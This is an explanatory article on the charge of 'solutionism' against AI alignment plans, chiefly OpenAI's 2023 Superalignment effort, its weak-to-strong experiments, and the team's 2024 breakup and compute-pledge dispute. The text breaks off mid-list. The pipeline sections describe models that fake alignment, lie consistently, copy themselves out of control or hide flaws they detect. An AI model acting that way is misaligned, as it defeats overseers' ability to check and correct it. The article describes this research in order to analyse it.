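# AI developers' plans to solve alignment by technical breakthroughs and automated research, and the charge of solutionism

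## The solutionism charge and how to test it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The concern goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the modern field to that warning. The goal is less settled than this definition suggests, because researchers use "alignment" for aligning a system with an instruction, the intention behind it, the user's longer-term interests or the values of a society, and these can conflict.

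Stronger systems make the problem harder because the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe how it works. Researchers collect people's preferences among a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to predict how far people would approve of any new output, and then tune the original model against those predictions. People can usually judge a travel itinerary, but they may fail to judge a very long computer program, and they would do worse with the output of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Methods for supervising AI on work that humans cannot easily judge, often with AI assistance, are called scalable oversight. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards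 Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda of AI safety to an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed scalable oversight among its five problems.

Several leading developers hope to overcome the difficulty with more AI. In outline, a company builds an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little or no human direction. Its staff check and align that system while it is still weak enough for them to judge. The system then works out how to align a more capable one, which can help with the next. OpenAI announced such a plan, called Superalignment, in 2023. Anthropic's "Core Views" includes a related bet that safety research needs access to frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, an article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public,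 pointed out that the company must first align the AI that is to do the aligning. This need not be fatal, because a system of roughly human ability may be much easier to align than one far beyond it, but the plan depends heavily on whether that is true.

Critics also object to the choice of a technical approach in the first place. They accuse developers of solutionism, which means assuming that technology will solve a problem and so overlooking answers that are not technical. This is a claim about how developers think, and a failed plan does not prove it. A company without great faith in technology might still underfund a good plan, or rush because a competitor is close behind.

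### Morozov's book and the courtroom example

The word "solutionism" owes its present use to Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, and his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In an extract published in the magazine Policy Options, Morozov describes a Silicon Valley habit of recasting complex social situations as neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions. He took the term from architecture and urban planning, where it meant a preference for monumental, narrow-minded answers to contentious questions. He argues that solutionists go wrong before they propose an answer, because they presume the problem instead of investigating it. He thinks the supposed problem often isn't one, since inefficiency and ambiguity in politics, for example, are frequently virtues.

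Morozov's extended example is higher education. Online courses can teach facts cheaply to hundreds of thousands of students, who grade one another's work. But if education means learning to think critically, Morozov argues, these courses solve a different problem from the one universities exist to solve. He cites Adam Falk, then president of Williams College, who reported that personal contact with professors predicted students' intellectual success there better than grades or choice of subject did. Both kinds of teaching could coexist in principle, but in practice administrators watch costs and choose the cheaper one, and support for slower, more demanding reform declines.

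Only part of this applies to AI. Hardly anyone thinks it is actually good for a powerful system to work against its users. The education story applies better, since a promised technical answer to AI risk could similarly reduce support for regulation or delay. Morozov also says that he does not advocate inaction, but that urgency alone does not make a technological answer legitimate. He admits that his term is pejorative, and a reviewer in LSE's *Book Review* (2013) found the book inconsistent as well as inspiring. Anyone who wants to use the word as a finding needs more exact criteria.

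Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made a narrower version of the charge in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They described five traps that researchers fall into in fair machine learning, the field that tries to build algorithms free of unjust bias. One is the solutionism trap, the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. They argue that a team that starts from a model can take in more and more of the social setting and still never ask whether anyone should build the tool.

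Their main example is pretrial risk assessment. Software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing, and a judge sees the score before choosing between release, bail and detention. Engineers can set the score's thresholds so that racial disparity stays below a fixed percentage. That guarantee covers only the scores, but the judge's decision is what affects the defendant. A judge who follows the scores only some of the time, or departs from them more often for one group, can undo the guarantee. The engineers might model the judges too, but that would leave open how arresting officers and prosecutors bias the data, what criminal justice is for, and whether "failure to appear" is in practice a proxy for being poor. If it is, a court might do better to change its bail rules than to buy a more accurate score, but a project that began with the score has no stage for comparing the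 two.

Selbst and colleagues name two situations in which starting from technology may be a mistake, no matter how good the modelling becomes. In the first, the goal is politically contested or keeps shifting, so writing it into code would lock in one side's answer. In the second, a faithful model would need more information or computation than anyone could supply, and a rough approximation is as likely to do harm as good. They nevertheless consider most of the technical research excellent on its own terms.

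Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, extended the analysis of traps to AI safety. They observed that fairness researchers had grown more willing to discuss cases where a technical intervention is not desirable, such as police use of facial recognition. In AI safety they found some work on policy and arms races, but the core of the field treated alignment largely as a formal problem, using tools from game theory. The field was small at the time, and its main questions became matters of company strategy only several years later.

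### How critics apply it to AI safety

In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a related argument. They called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and held that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They noted that large companies were reportedly funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises what they found missing: accountability for the companies, governance of the technology, and attention to the values of more than one group.

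This is a claim that technical work is insufficient, which is milder than saying that it is the wrong answer. Lazar's remarks at a Stanford workshop in November 2023 support this reading. According to Valenzuela and Harding, he wanted deep technical work combined with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power, and did not propose replacing the technical work.

*Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (Pi, 2025) goes further and takes the solutionism trap directly from Selbst and colleagues. Pi, a researcher at the University of Warwick, sees three symptoms in the field. First, researchers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as inevitable, so they ask how to make it safe but not whether anyone should want it. Second, they neglect power, although the companies that build AGI also fund much of the research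 and so influence which questions seem legitimate. Third, they leave governance to closed groups of experts. Pi disputes inevitability by citing nuclear weapons and research on human embryos, where societies limited research and development as well as use. As an alternative to closed expertise, Pi cites the consultations for the AI Action Summit in France, which drew more than 10,000 contributions from citizens, though mostly from Europe and America.

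Only the complaint about inevitability matches the trap, because it concerns an option that people no longer consider. The complaints about funding and expertise may well be justified, but they can be true even where no one expects technology to solve the problem. For example, a government that banned frontier AI after a private meeting with specialists could equally be accused of technocracy. Pi's commentary is also short and general. It does not examine any developer's safety plan in detail, so it does not show whether a particular company has ruled out the option of not building.

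Critics seldom separate the charge of solutionism from a charge about financial incentives, though the two call for different remedies. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), for example, repeats an earlier finding that proposals from the AI safety community had converged on a narrow set of technical solutions. It also quotes the view that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". If that view is right, the narrowness may have less to do with a belief in technology than with what customers will pay for.

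Großmann has made the most technical version of the case. He argues that alignment has no stable target, that no one can guarantee it in general even for a fixed target, and that aligned systems could still do serious harm together. For the second claim, he cites computer science results. Deciding whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property over all its possible inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. For architectures able to carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, so no procedure can always answer it. For the third claim, he cites an experiment with models trained to follow the written principles of Claude, Anthropic's model. Multi-agent teams of these models met business goals more effectively than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria.

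These arguments count more against a proof of safety than against a plan to reduce risk. The hardness results concern the worst case, as Großmann concedes, and it may be quite possible to check a narrow property of a restricted system. He also grants that none of the group experiments showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. He replies that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. That seems right, and it matters a great deal for any plan that hands research to many copies of one system. It does not make the research futile, and Großmann does not claim that it does. He wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional measures, and worries that waiting for a final solution will delay them.

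### Why the technical problem does not go away

A problem can be real and need solving even if it is only part of a larger one. Courts would still need accurate records if they stopped using risk scores. Similarly, if anyone builds superintelligence, it will matter very much whether they can make it do what they intend, however good the laws are.

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper urges people to think of safety as a continuing struggle rather than a technical alignment problem. One reader argues in a comment on the post that, to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence or find adequate safety practices and make sure people follow them. Finding the practices is largely technical work. Enforcing them is institutional work, which can't help if nobody knows which practices to enforce. On this view, a laboratory isn't wrong to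 work on alignment, but it would make a mistake if it forgot about enforcement or stopped considering the option of never building superintelligence.

Many people in the field accept this division. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* discusses technical means of preventing large-scale harm, but says at the outset that they alone cannot deal with mass surveillance or the strengthening of authoritarian governments. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of alignment research, includes a section that takes a sociotechnical perspective. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) treats it as a stereotype that alignment researchers see only technical problems, and points out that both they and their critics in AI ethics support regulation, often the same proposals. Safety researchers including Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches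 to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which aims to extend safety work in the direction Lazar and Nelson wanted.

The stereotype does have some basis. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work did much to start the field, calling alignment "a technical problem". The essay also notes that many people who fear extinction from AI strongly criticise the approaches of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would be unfair to infer a company's plan from the field's views, or the reverse.

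Krueger had already given the insider's version of the critique in a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He argued that safety is an expensive common good, and that developers will invest too little in it because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Even if alignment succeeds, he said, AI that obeys its developer may give a few people extreme power, and if it obeys each user instead, existing laws and norms may not cope with what millions of suddenly more capable people do. He concluded that humanity may need to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

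Technical theory can itself support the social case. At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented a result he proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose someone cares about several independent features of the world, but an optimiser pursues a proxy that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the optimiser eventually makes things arbitrarily bad by that person's standard, because it sacrifices the omitted features to gain more of the included ones. If each feature stands for what a different group of people cares about, the same mathematics implies that a group the designers ignore will end up worse off. The result depends on the features being independent, and members of the audience doubted that this holds in real systems. Still, it gives alignment researchers a technical reason to care who sets the goal.

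### Four tests

Despite the dispute so far, "solutionism" is still not defined precisely enough to apply to a company's plan. The four questions below are this reference's own reading of the charge. Neither Morozov nor Selbst and colleagues put it in this form. The facts of a given case may bear on only one or two of the questions.

1. Framing: does the developer define the risk as a technical problem?
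2. Alternatives: does not building, or building later, stay a live option with stated conditions?
3. Institution: does the plan secure the resources, authority and process that the technical work needs?
4. Licence: does the developer use a solution it expects later to justify development now?

A technical framing is weak evidence of solutionism on its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann quotes this position as an example of treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all, and he has a point about the framing. But the institute hardly overlooks the option of not building AI, since it is calling for a halt.

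In the alternatives test, a company's conditions for stopping matter more than its stated willingness to stop. Almost any company will say that it would stop if things became too dangerous. If it names neither a finding that would make it stop nor a person with the power to order a halt, the option is mainly nominal. This test is the closest to the complaint by Selbst and colleagues that nobody ever got as far as asking whether to build.

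Licence concerns whether a developer studies alignment and builds once it knows how, or builds now because it expects to know how by the time it matters. In the second case, the developer is relying on an expected breakthrough as a safeguard that does not yet exist. Krueger describes a mechanism that adds to the risk, which he calls the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is of little use, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and profitable well before it becomes trustworthy, and the pressure to deploy it grows. Developers would face the same pressure to deploy an automated alignment researcher, since a system able to do good alignment research could probably also help build more capable AI.

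Failing only the institution test may show neglect rather than solutionism, because someone who sincerely believed that technology would solve the problem would have every reason to fund it. A company that announces a research programme and then withholds staff or computing power has neglected the technical solution too. A court that buys risk software and never shows its judges how to read the scores has managed the software badly, but this doesn't settle whether it should have bought it. Neglect could in principle grow out of solutionism, if managers assume that a breakthrough will come cheaply and without much organisation. Showing this takes evidence of what they expected and what they permitted because of it, which falls under the licence test.

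Failing the tests of alternatives or licence does not settle the charge if the developer had another reason to continue. "If we stop, a less careful company will get there first" is an argument about competitors, and a person could accept it while thinking that alignment will probably fail. Revenue can also motivate a developer to continue, without any argument. Public statements are imperfect evidence of motive, especially from firms with something to sell. The charge is strongest where a developer gives expected technical success as its reason for continuing, and then acts as though that success were enough.

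## OpenAI's Superalignment plan of 2023

OpenAI announced its Superalignment plan on 5 July 2023. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, had published the plan's central idea in March 2022 in a post called "An MVP for alignment". MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike meant an AI system about as capable as a human researcher and aligned well enough to help with the rest of the alignment problem. He admitted a drawback, which is quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Because most empirical alignment research resembles other machine learning research, AI might already be automating the work that makes AI more capable by the time a system could contribute much to alignment.

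### From human feedback to automated research

That August, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out a fuller version in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They proposed to train AI systems on human feedback, then to train systems that help people evaluate other systems, and eventually systems that do alignment research. The company already had some evidence for the earlier steps. It had used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a family of language models that follow instructions, and people preferred their responses to those of an untuned model 100 times larger. In another experiment, a model criticized its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average.

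Leike and his co-authors proposed automating alignment research partly because they thought it very difficult to find a method that would keep working however capable AI became. Judging alignment research seemed to them substantially easier than producing it, so people could leave more and more of the production to AI and spend their own time on review. The AI would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which ought to make it easier to align than a general system or one much smarter than people. Language models seemed like good candidates because they had learned a great deal about human values from the internet and did not, without further training, pursue goals of their own.

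The three researchers also listed ways the approach might fail. The most serious was that even the least capable system able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless it was already properly aligned. OpenAI would then get little help from its own models. They admitted that the company was investing too little in robustness (making systems behave well in unusual conditions) and in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The 2023 plan included both.

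The 2023 plan was much more ambitious. In 2022 Leike and his co-authors had thought that existing ideas would probably be enough to build a useful research assistant. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, wrote that controlling superintelligence would take "scientific and technical breakthroughs". They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical challenges because they believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade. They were to lead a new team, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort, a pledge that was later disputed.

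Leike explained the terms of the pledge in Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. "Secured to date" covered all the computing power OpenAI had access to or had on order. He thought the pledged share might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. He said people would have doubted a promise of a much larger share, because OpenAI also wanted to train frontier models. The team had about 20 people, and he did not expect it to pass 100 within the four years. Most of the extra labour was to come from copies of the automated researcher, so he described the strategy as turning computing power into alignment.

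### What "roughly human-level" meant

OpenAI announced that it would build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher. Leike expected its abilities to be uneven, not equivalent to one employee's, because AI systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others. He therefore expected to hand over the work one type of task at a time. To get a large benefit, he wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. The high share matters because, if the work left to people is the bottleneck, automating a share *p* of the work multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *p*). Automating 90% gives at most ten times the output, and 99.9% gives at most a thousand times.

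Leike divided alignment research tasks into two kinds. One is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results, which he expected the industry to automate anyway. The other is specific to alignment, such as choosing which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or deciding what to do next after a paper. The Superalignment team's job was to automate this second kind. Leike acknowledged that experts disagree most about these tasks, so it is hard to say what counts as doing them well.

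"Human-level" was partly a safety condition, because Leike wanted a system that was good at research but not too good at lying consistently or at copying itself out of the company's control ("self-exfiltration"). OpenAI could measure these abilities separately and compare them with how useful the system was. Daniel Filan, the host, asked whether such a system could exist, since a good alignment researcher needs creativity, planning and a deep understanding of how AI goes wrong. Leike called this an empirical question. He thought small, self-contained tasks that do not require long-run goals could add up to most of the research. Training the system on such tasks might make it a less capable researcher than training it on whole projects would, but OpenAI could accept this because the system would not have to compete in a market.

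Leike expected the first automated researchers to start by aligning the next version of themselves. That version could then try a wider range of approaches, perhaps including formal proofs about a learning algorithm. His rough schedule allowed two years to find techniques that could align the automated researcher and a third year to finish it, if capable enough models existed by then. That left about one year for the researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

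### The pipeline

To align the automated researcher, the team planned to develop a training method, validate the resulting model, and then test the whole procedure on deliberately misaligned models.

OpenAI relied mainly on scalable oversight for the training signal. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes a program and another writes a critique of it. A reviewer who would have missed a bug may easily recognise it once the critique points it out. Researchers can measure the benefit by taking a sound answer, adding a subtle flaw to a copy, and showing a reviewer one of the two at random. The AI assistance works if people who have it find the flaw more often than people who don't.

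A related measurement tests whether the assistant can detect flaws that it does not report. Researchers train a copy of the model to distinguish sound answers from flawed ones, then see how often the model mentions the flaw when simply asked for a critique. If the trained copy detects 90% of the flaws but the critiques mention only 50%, the model has information about many flaws that its critiques leave out. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap and said a large one would be very worrying. A small gap does not rule out another problem, which Filan raised. People might reward critiques that merely sound right, then use those critiques to train models that are even better at sounding right. Leike considered this a valid concern and wanted to measure how often it happens in practice.

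Even good oversight covers only the cases that someone examines, so the team also studied generalization, meaning how a model behaves on tasks unlike those people supervised. Leike had originally hoped to avoid relying on generalization, because researchers understood it poorly. He had planned to keep checking random samples of the system's work, so that the cases people saw resembled the ones they did not. By the time of the interview, he thought the team might learn enough about generalization to use it.

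For validation, Leike wanted methods that the team kept out of training, so that they would provide independent evidence. These included automated searches for inputs that make the model behave badly and automated searches of the model's internals. OpenAI had already tried a version of the second method, using GPT-4 to write an explanation of what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to. Leike conceded that the explanations were generally not very good. He considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but potentially very useful, for example as a kind of lie detector. He also suggested training two models by different methods and using each method to check the model trained by the other.

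The final part, the stress test, was meant to check whether the rest of the plan would catch a model that pretends to be aligned. The team would deliberately train such a model, but give it a harmless secret goal, like getting someone to say a certain phrase. Leike compared this to paying someone to break into a building and shake your hand. The team wanted to learn how much help a model needs before it can lie consistently enough to pass the checks. This is a sensible experiment, although success would show only that the methods catch the kinds of deception that researchers know how to produce.

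### The weak-to-strong experiment

In the team's main published experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise a system much smarter than themselves. No such system existed, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence. Because people knew the right answers to the tasks, the researchers could measure how much the large model learned from the small one.

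A large model trained on a small model's answers might simply learn to copy them, mistakes included. The researchers hoped it would do better than the small model because a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text. If it can write complicated code, for example, it probably also contains the information needed to judge whether code does what the user asked. The small model's answers then only have to indicate which task to do, not teach the large model how to do it.

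The procedure was simple. The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They fine-tuned the large model, the "student", on those labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance from the weak model to the ceiling that the student covers:

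PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the right answers gets 1.

A more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In a smaller experiment with images, the weak model classified 56.6% of them correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. A student based on a stronger model reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42. The second student left more of its ability unused, and in a superintelligence the unused part could be very large.

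For the main experiments, Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tried three families of tasks:

- **Language.** The 22 standard datasets covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and the researchers turned each into yes-or-no questions. PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students.
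- **Chess puzzles.** The student had to find the best first move. With the smallest teachers PGR was close to zero, though it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, it fell as the student grew.
- **Reward modelling.** The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, using OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

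The reward modelling result was the worst of the three, and it matters most for the plan because a reward model supplies the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that this standard method would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They then tried to improve on these figures. On the language tasks, what helped most was an "auxiliary confidence loss", an addition to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own judgment when it disagrees with the teacher. The usual objective penalises the student for differing from the weak label. The new one, in their notation, is

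L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's estimate of the probability that the answer to question x is "yes", and f_w(x) is the teacher's. The term f̂(x) is the student's estimate rounded to 0 or 1, CE (cross-entropy) is a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and α is the weight given to the student's rounded estimate. In effect, the student trains towards a weighted average of the teacher's estimate and its own rounded one. Suppose that the teacher puts the probability of "yes" at 0.4, the student puts it at 0.9, which rounds to 1, and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, whereas in ordinary training it would be 0.4. The researchers started α at zero and raised it gradually during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students.

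This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. The version they used also sets the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes". That is practical only for questions with few possible answers, so it is not practical for an open-ended research proposal.

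OpenAI's researchers tried bootstrapping on chess, with a small model teaching a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one again. This was a small-scale version of the Superalignment plan. Using two intermediate models improved the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the bigger students. In preliminary tests, however, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward models, extra training on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, raised PGR by some 10 to 20 percentage points.

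### Why the results may flatter the method

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment differed from the real problem. The most important difference is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, since they learn from human text. A superhuman model under human supervision might then learn to give the answers its supervisors would give, including their errors. The large models in the experiment were rather bad at copying the small models that taught them, and the largest copied their teachers' mistakes least. To test what would happen if copying were easy, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the favourable results depended on the kind of mistakes the teacher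 made.

A related test trained student models on labels with the same number of errors distributed in different ways. The students could often learn the right answers despite random errors, but they learned systematic errors too. People's mistakes in judging difficult research are unlikely to be random. People tend to share blind spots, and they may approve of an argument because it is well written.

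Another problem is that the models had probably seen many of the tasks, or similar ones, in their initial training on human text. Superhuman knowledge won't appear in such text, so it may be harder to draw out of a future model. The image experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the students had never seen labelled pictures in their initial training and still outperformed their teacher.

Students also began to fit their teachers' errors during training. In reward modelling, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which supervisors of a superintelligence would not have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave theoretical bounds that also support caution about training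 too long on weak labels.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues listed the assumptions behind a plan based on this method. They assumed that a model would not already be deceiving people right after its initial training, and that AI would improve gradually enough for moderately superhuman models to finish the alignment work before far more capable ones were built. They did not claim these assumptions were true by default. They also expected the first model able to automate alignment research to be superhuman in important respects, so the phrase "roughly human-level" is more reassuring than it should be.

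The paper is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers took the technical problem seriously. They published the poor result on ChatGPT's own data alongside the good ones, and said that aligning superhuman models would need qualitatively new techniques. The paper cannot show whether the company had considered any other way of solving the problem.

### Framing and alternatives

The announcement's framing seems at first to support the charge of solutionism. Leike and Sutskever called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and appealed to machine learning experts who had never worked on it. They also mentioned interdisciplinary experts, whose role was to make sure that OpenAI's technical solutions took account of society's concerns. On this reading, social questions matter as inputs to engineering. The announcement also included a team, a deadline and a fifth of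 the company's computing power for the technical work, and nothing comparable for anything else.

The text also supports a more charitable reading. OpenAI wrote that managing the risks would require new institutions for governance as well as a solution to alignment. It presented the team as an addition to its work on misuse, bias and economic disruption. The Decoder's *Superalignment*, a news report on the launch, noted growing criticism that talk of extinction distracted from such present dangers. Leike was more explicit in the interview, saying that the team was working on how to align one AI system with one set of human values. He treated whose values these should be, and who may carry out very large training runs, as separate questions. He even worried about AI that faithfully serves corporations that act against people's interests.

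The charitable reading seems to me the better one on framing.

Leike said plainly that the problem was not wholly technical, which is consistent with a team calling its own share of it technical.

The alternatives test is harder for OpenAI to pass. Within weeks of the launch, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued in an opinion piece for The Information that the company should pause instead of trying to harness AI. The announcement came closest to discussing alternatives in a footnote, where Leike and Sutskever wrote that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety communities. If very high confidence could not be reached, they hoped their findings would let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately". They did not say what such a plan would be or who would decide on it.

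Filan asked Leike what would happen if, after four years, AI was capable enough but the alignment work had fallen short. Leike replied that OpenAI would have to tell the public, and that what happened next would depend on the state of the world, including whether the company could somehow get more time. He assumed that capabilities would advance regardless, because many people were working hard on them, and that the team would have to adapt its plan if progress was faster than expected. This is a reasonable attitude for the leader of a research team, who did not control the pace of progress, but OpenAI as a company did control part of it.

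Leike also described how a decision to wait might break down. In his example, a new system is probably aligned, a few experts are still worried, and deployment would earn a billion dollars a week. The company holds off for a week, then another, while the tests remain inconclusive and the commercial pressure mounts. He said the straightforward way to avoid this was to become very good at measuring alignment. Better measurement would help, but it is a technical answer to a problem of incentives, and it fails when the results are inconclusive, as they are in his example. A rule agreed beforehand about who can stop a deployment, and on what evidence, would address the pressure more directly. Leike did support one institutional safeguard, independent audits, because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe.

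He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from 60% a year earlier. This is optimistic but not blind faith, since it leaves a 15% chance of failure. OpenAI itself said the technology could lead to human extinction, so that chance of failure makes the lack of a stated stopping condition harder to excuse. The plan therefore does poorly on the alternatives test. A defender can fairly answer that a company would not set out its policy on halting development in a recruitment notice for a research team.

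## How the Superalignment team ended

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it and more than three years before its deadline. The team had lost much of its influence the previous November, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, sat on that board. He voted to fire Altman and told him the news, but after the staff rebelled, he said he deeply regretted his part. OpenAI took Altman back within days, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune magazine, that Sutskever never returned to work and no longer helped direct the team, although he did not formally leave the company until May.

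### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

In his farewell post, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike openly criticized the company when he explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. His most quoted complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

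Safety culture means the habits, priorities and incentives that determine how carefully an organisation handles hazards. Leike also complained, more concretely, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months, had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and was finding the research harder to do. The posts gave no figures and described no particular decision, so outsiders could not check either complaint at that point.

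OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs in the company, which it described as folding them into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, a newsletter from The Information, was more open to the change than most commentators, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. One argument for the change is that alignment researchers who work beside the people building the next model may affect that model more than a separate group could. But a separate group has its own budget and a leader who can defend it, and Leike's team had just lost both of its leaders.

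Altman first responded that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do", according to Business Insider. The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer reply, covered in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They defended the company's record, writing that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular and had helped to develop ways of assessing AI for catastrophic risks. They said it had also worked hard to release GPT-4 safely and had kept improving the model's behaviour based on what the company learned from real use. They expected the future to be harder, and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model and that it would be acceptable if this delayed releases. They closed by conceding that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and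 put their hopes in empirical understanding, in lines reprinted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024).

Kahn took the reply to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was building and spend less effort on theoretical ways to make later ones safe. "Theoretical" is a little unfair to the Superalignment team, whose main published work was a large set of experiments, but the approaches did differ. Altman and Brockman wanted a tight feedback loop of finding faults in a system and correcting them, whereas OpenAI had set up the team because people might be unable to find the faults in a system much smarter than themselves. In their reply, Altman and Brockman defended the company's general approach to safety but did not answer the complaint about computing power.

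### The dispute over the 20% pledge

Three days after that reply, Fortune published Kahn's account of the computing power. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that the team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its share came through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassess every quarter. When a new project comes up between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers can also ask for "flex" capacity, which is extra use of the specialised chips that train and run AI. The sources said that senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. According to one source, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to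 Kahn's requests for comment.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, because Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over chips. The sixth said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If the five are right, a fight about something else may have left the team without its protector, and the research suffered as a result. If the sixth is right, OpenAI had not properly provided for the pledge even when its chief scientist was there to defend it.

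It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible readings, each a share of the computing power secured by July 2023:

- 20% in each of the four years;
- 5% a year, which adds up to 20% over the four years;
- 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth, which would have to be between 14% and 17% to reach the same total.

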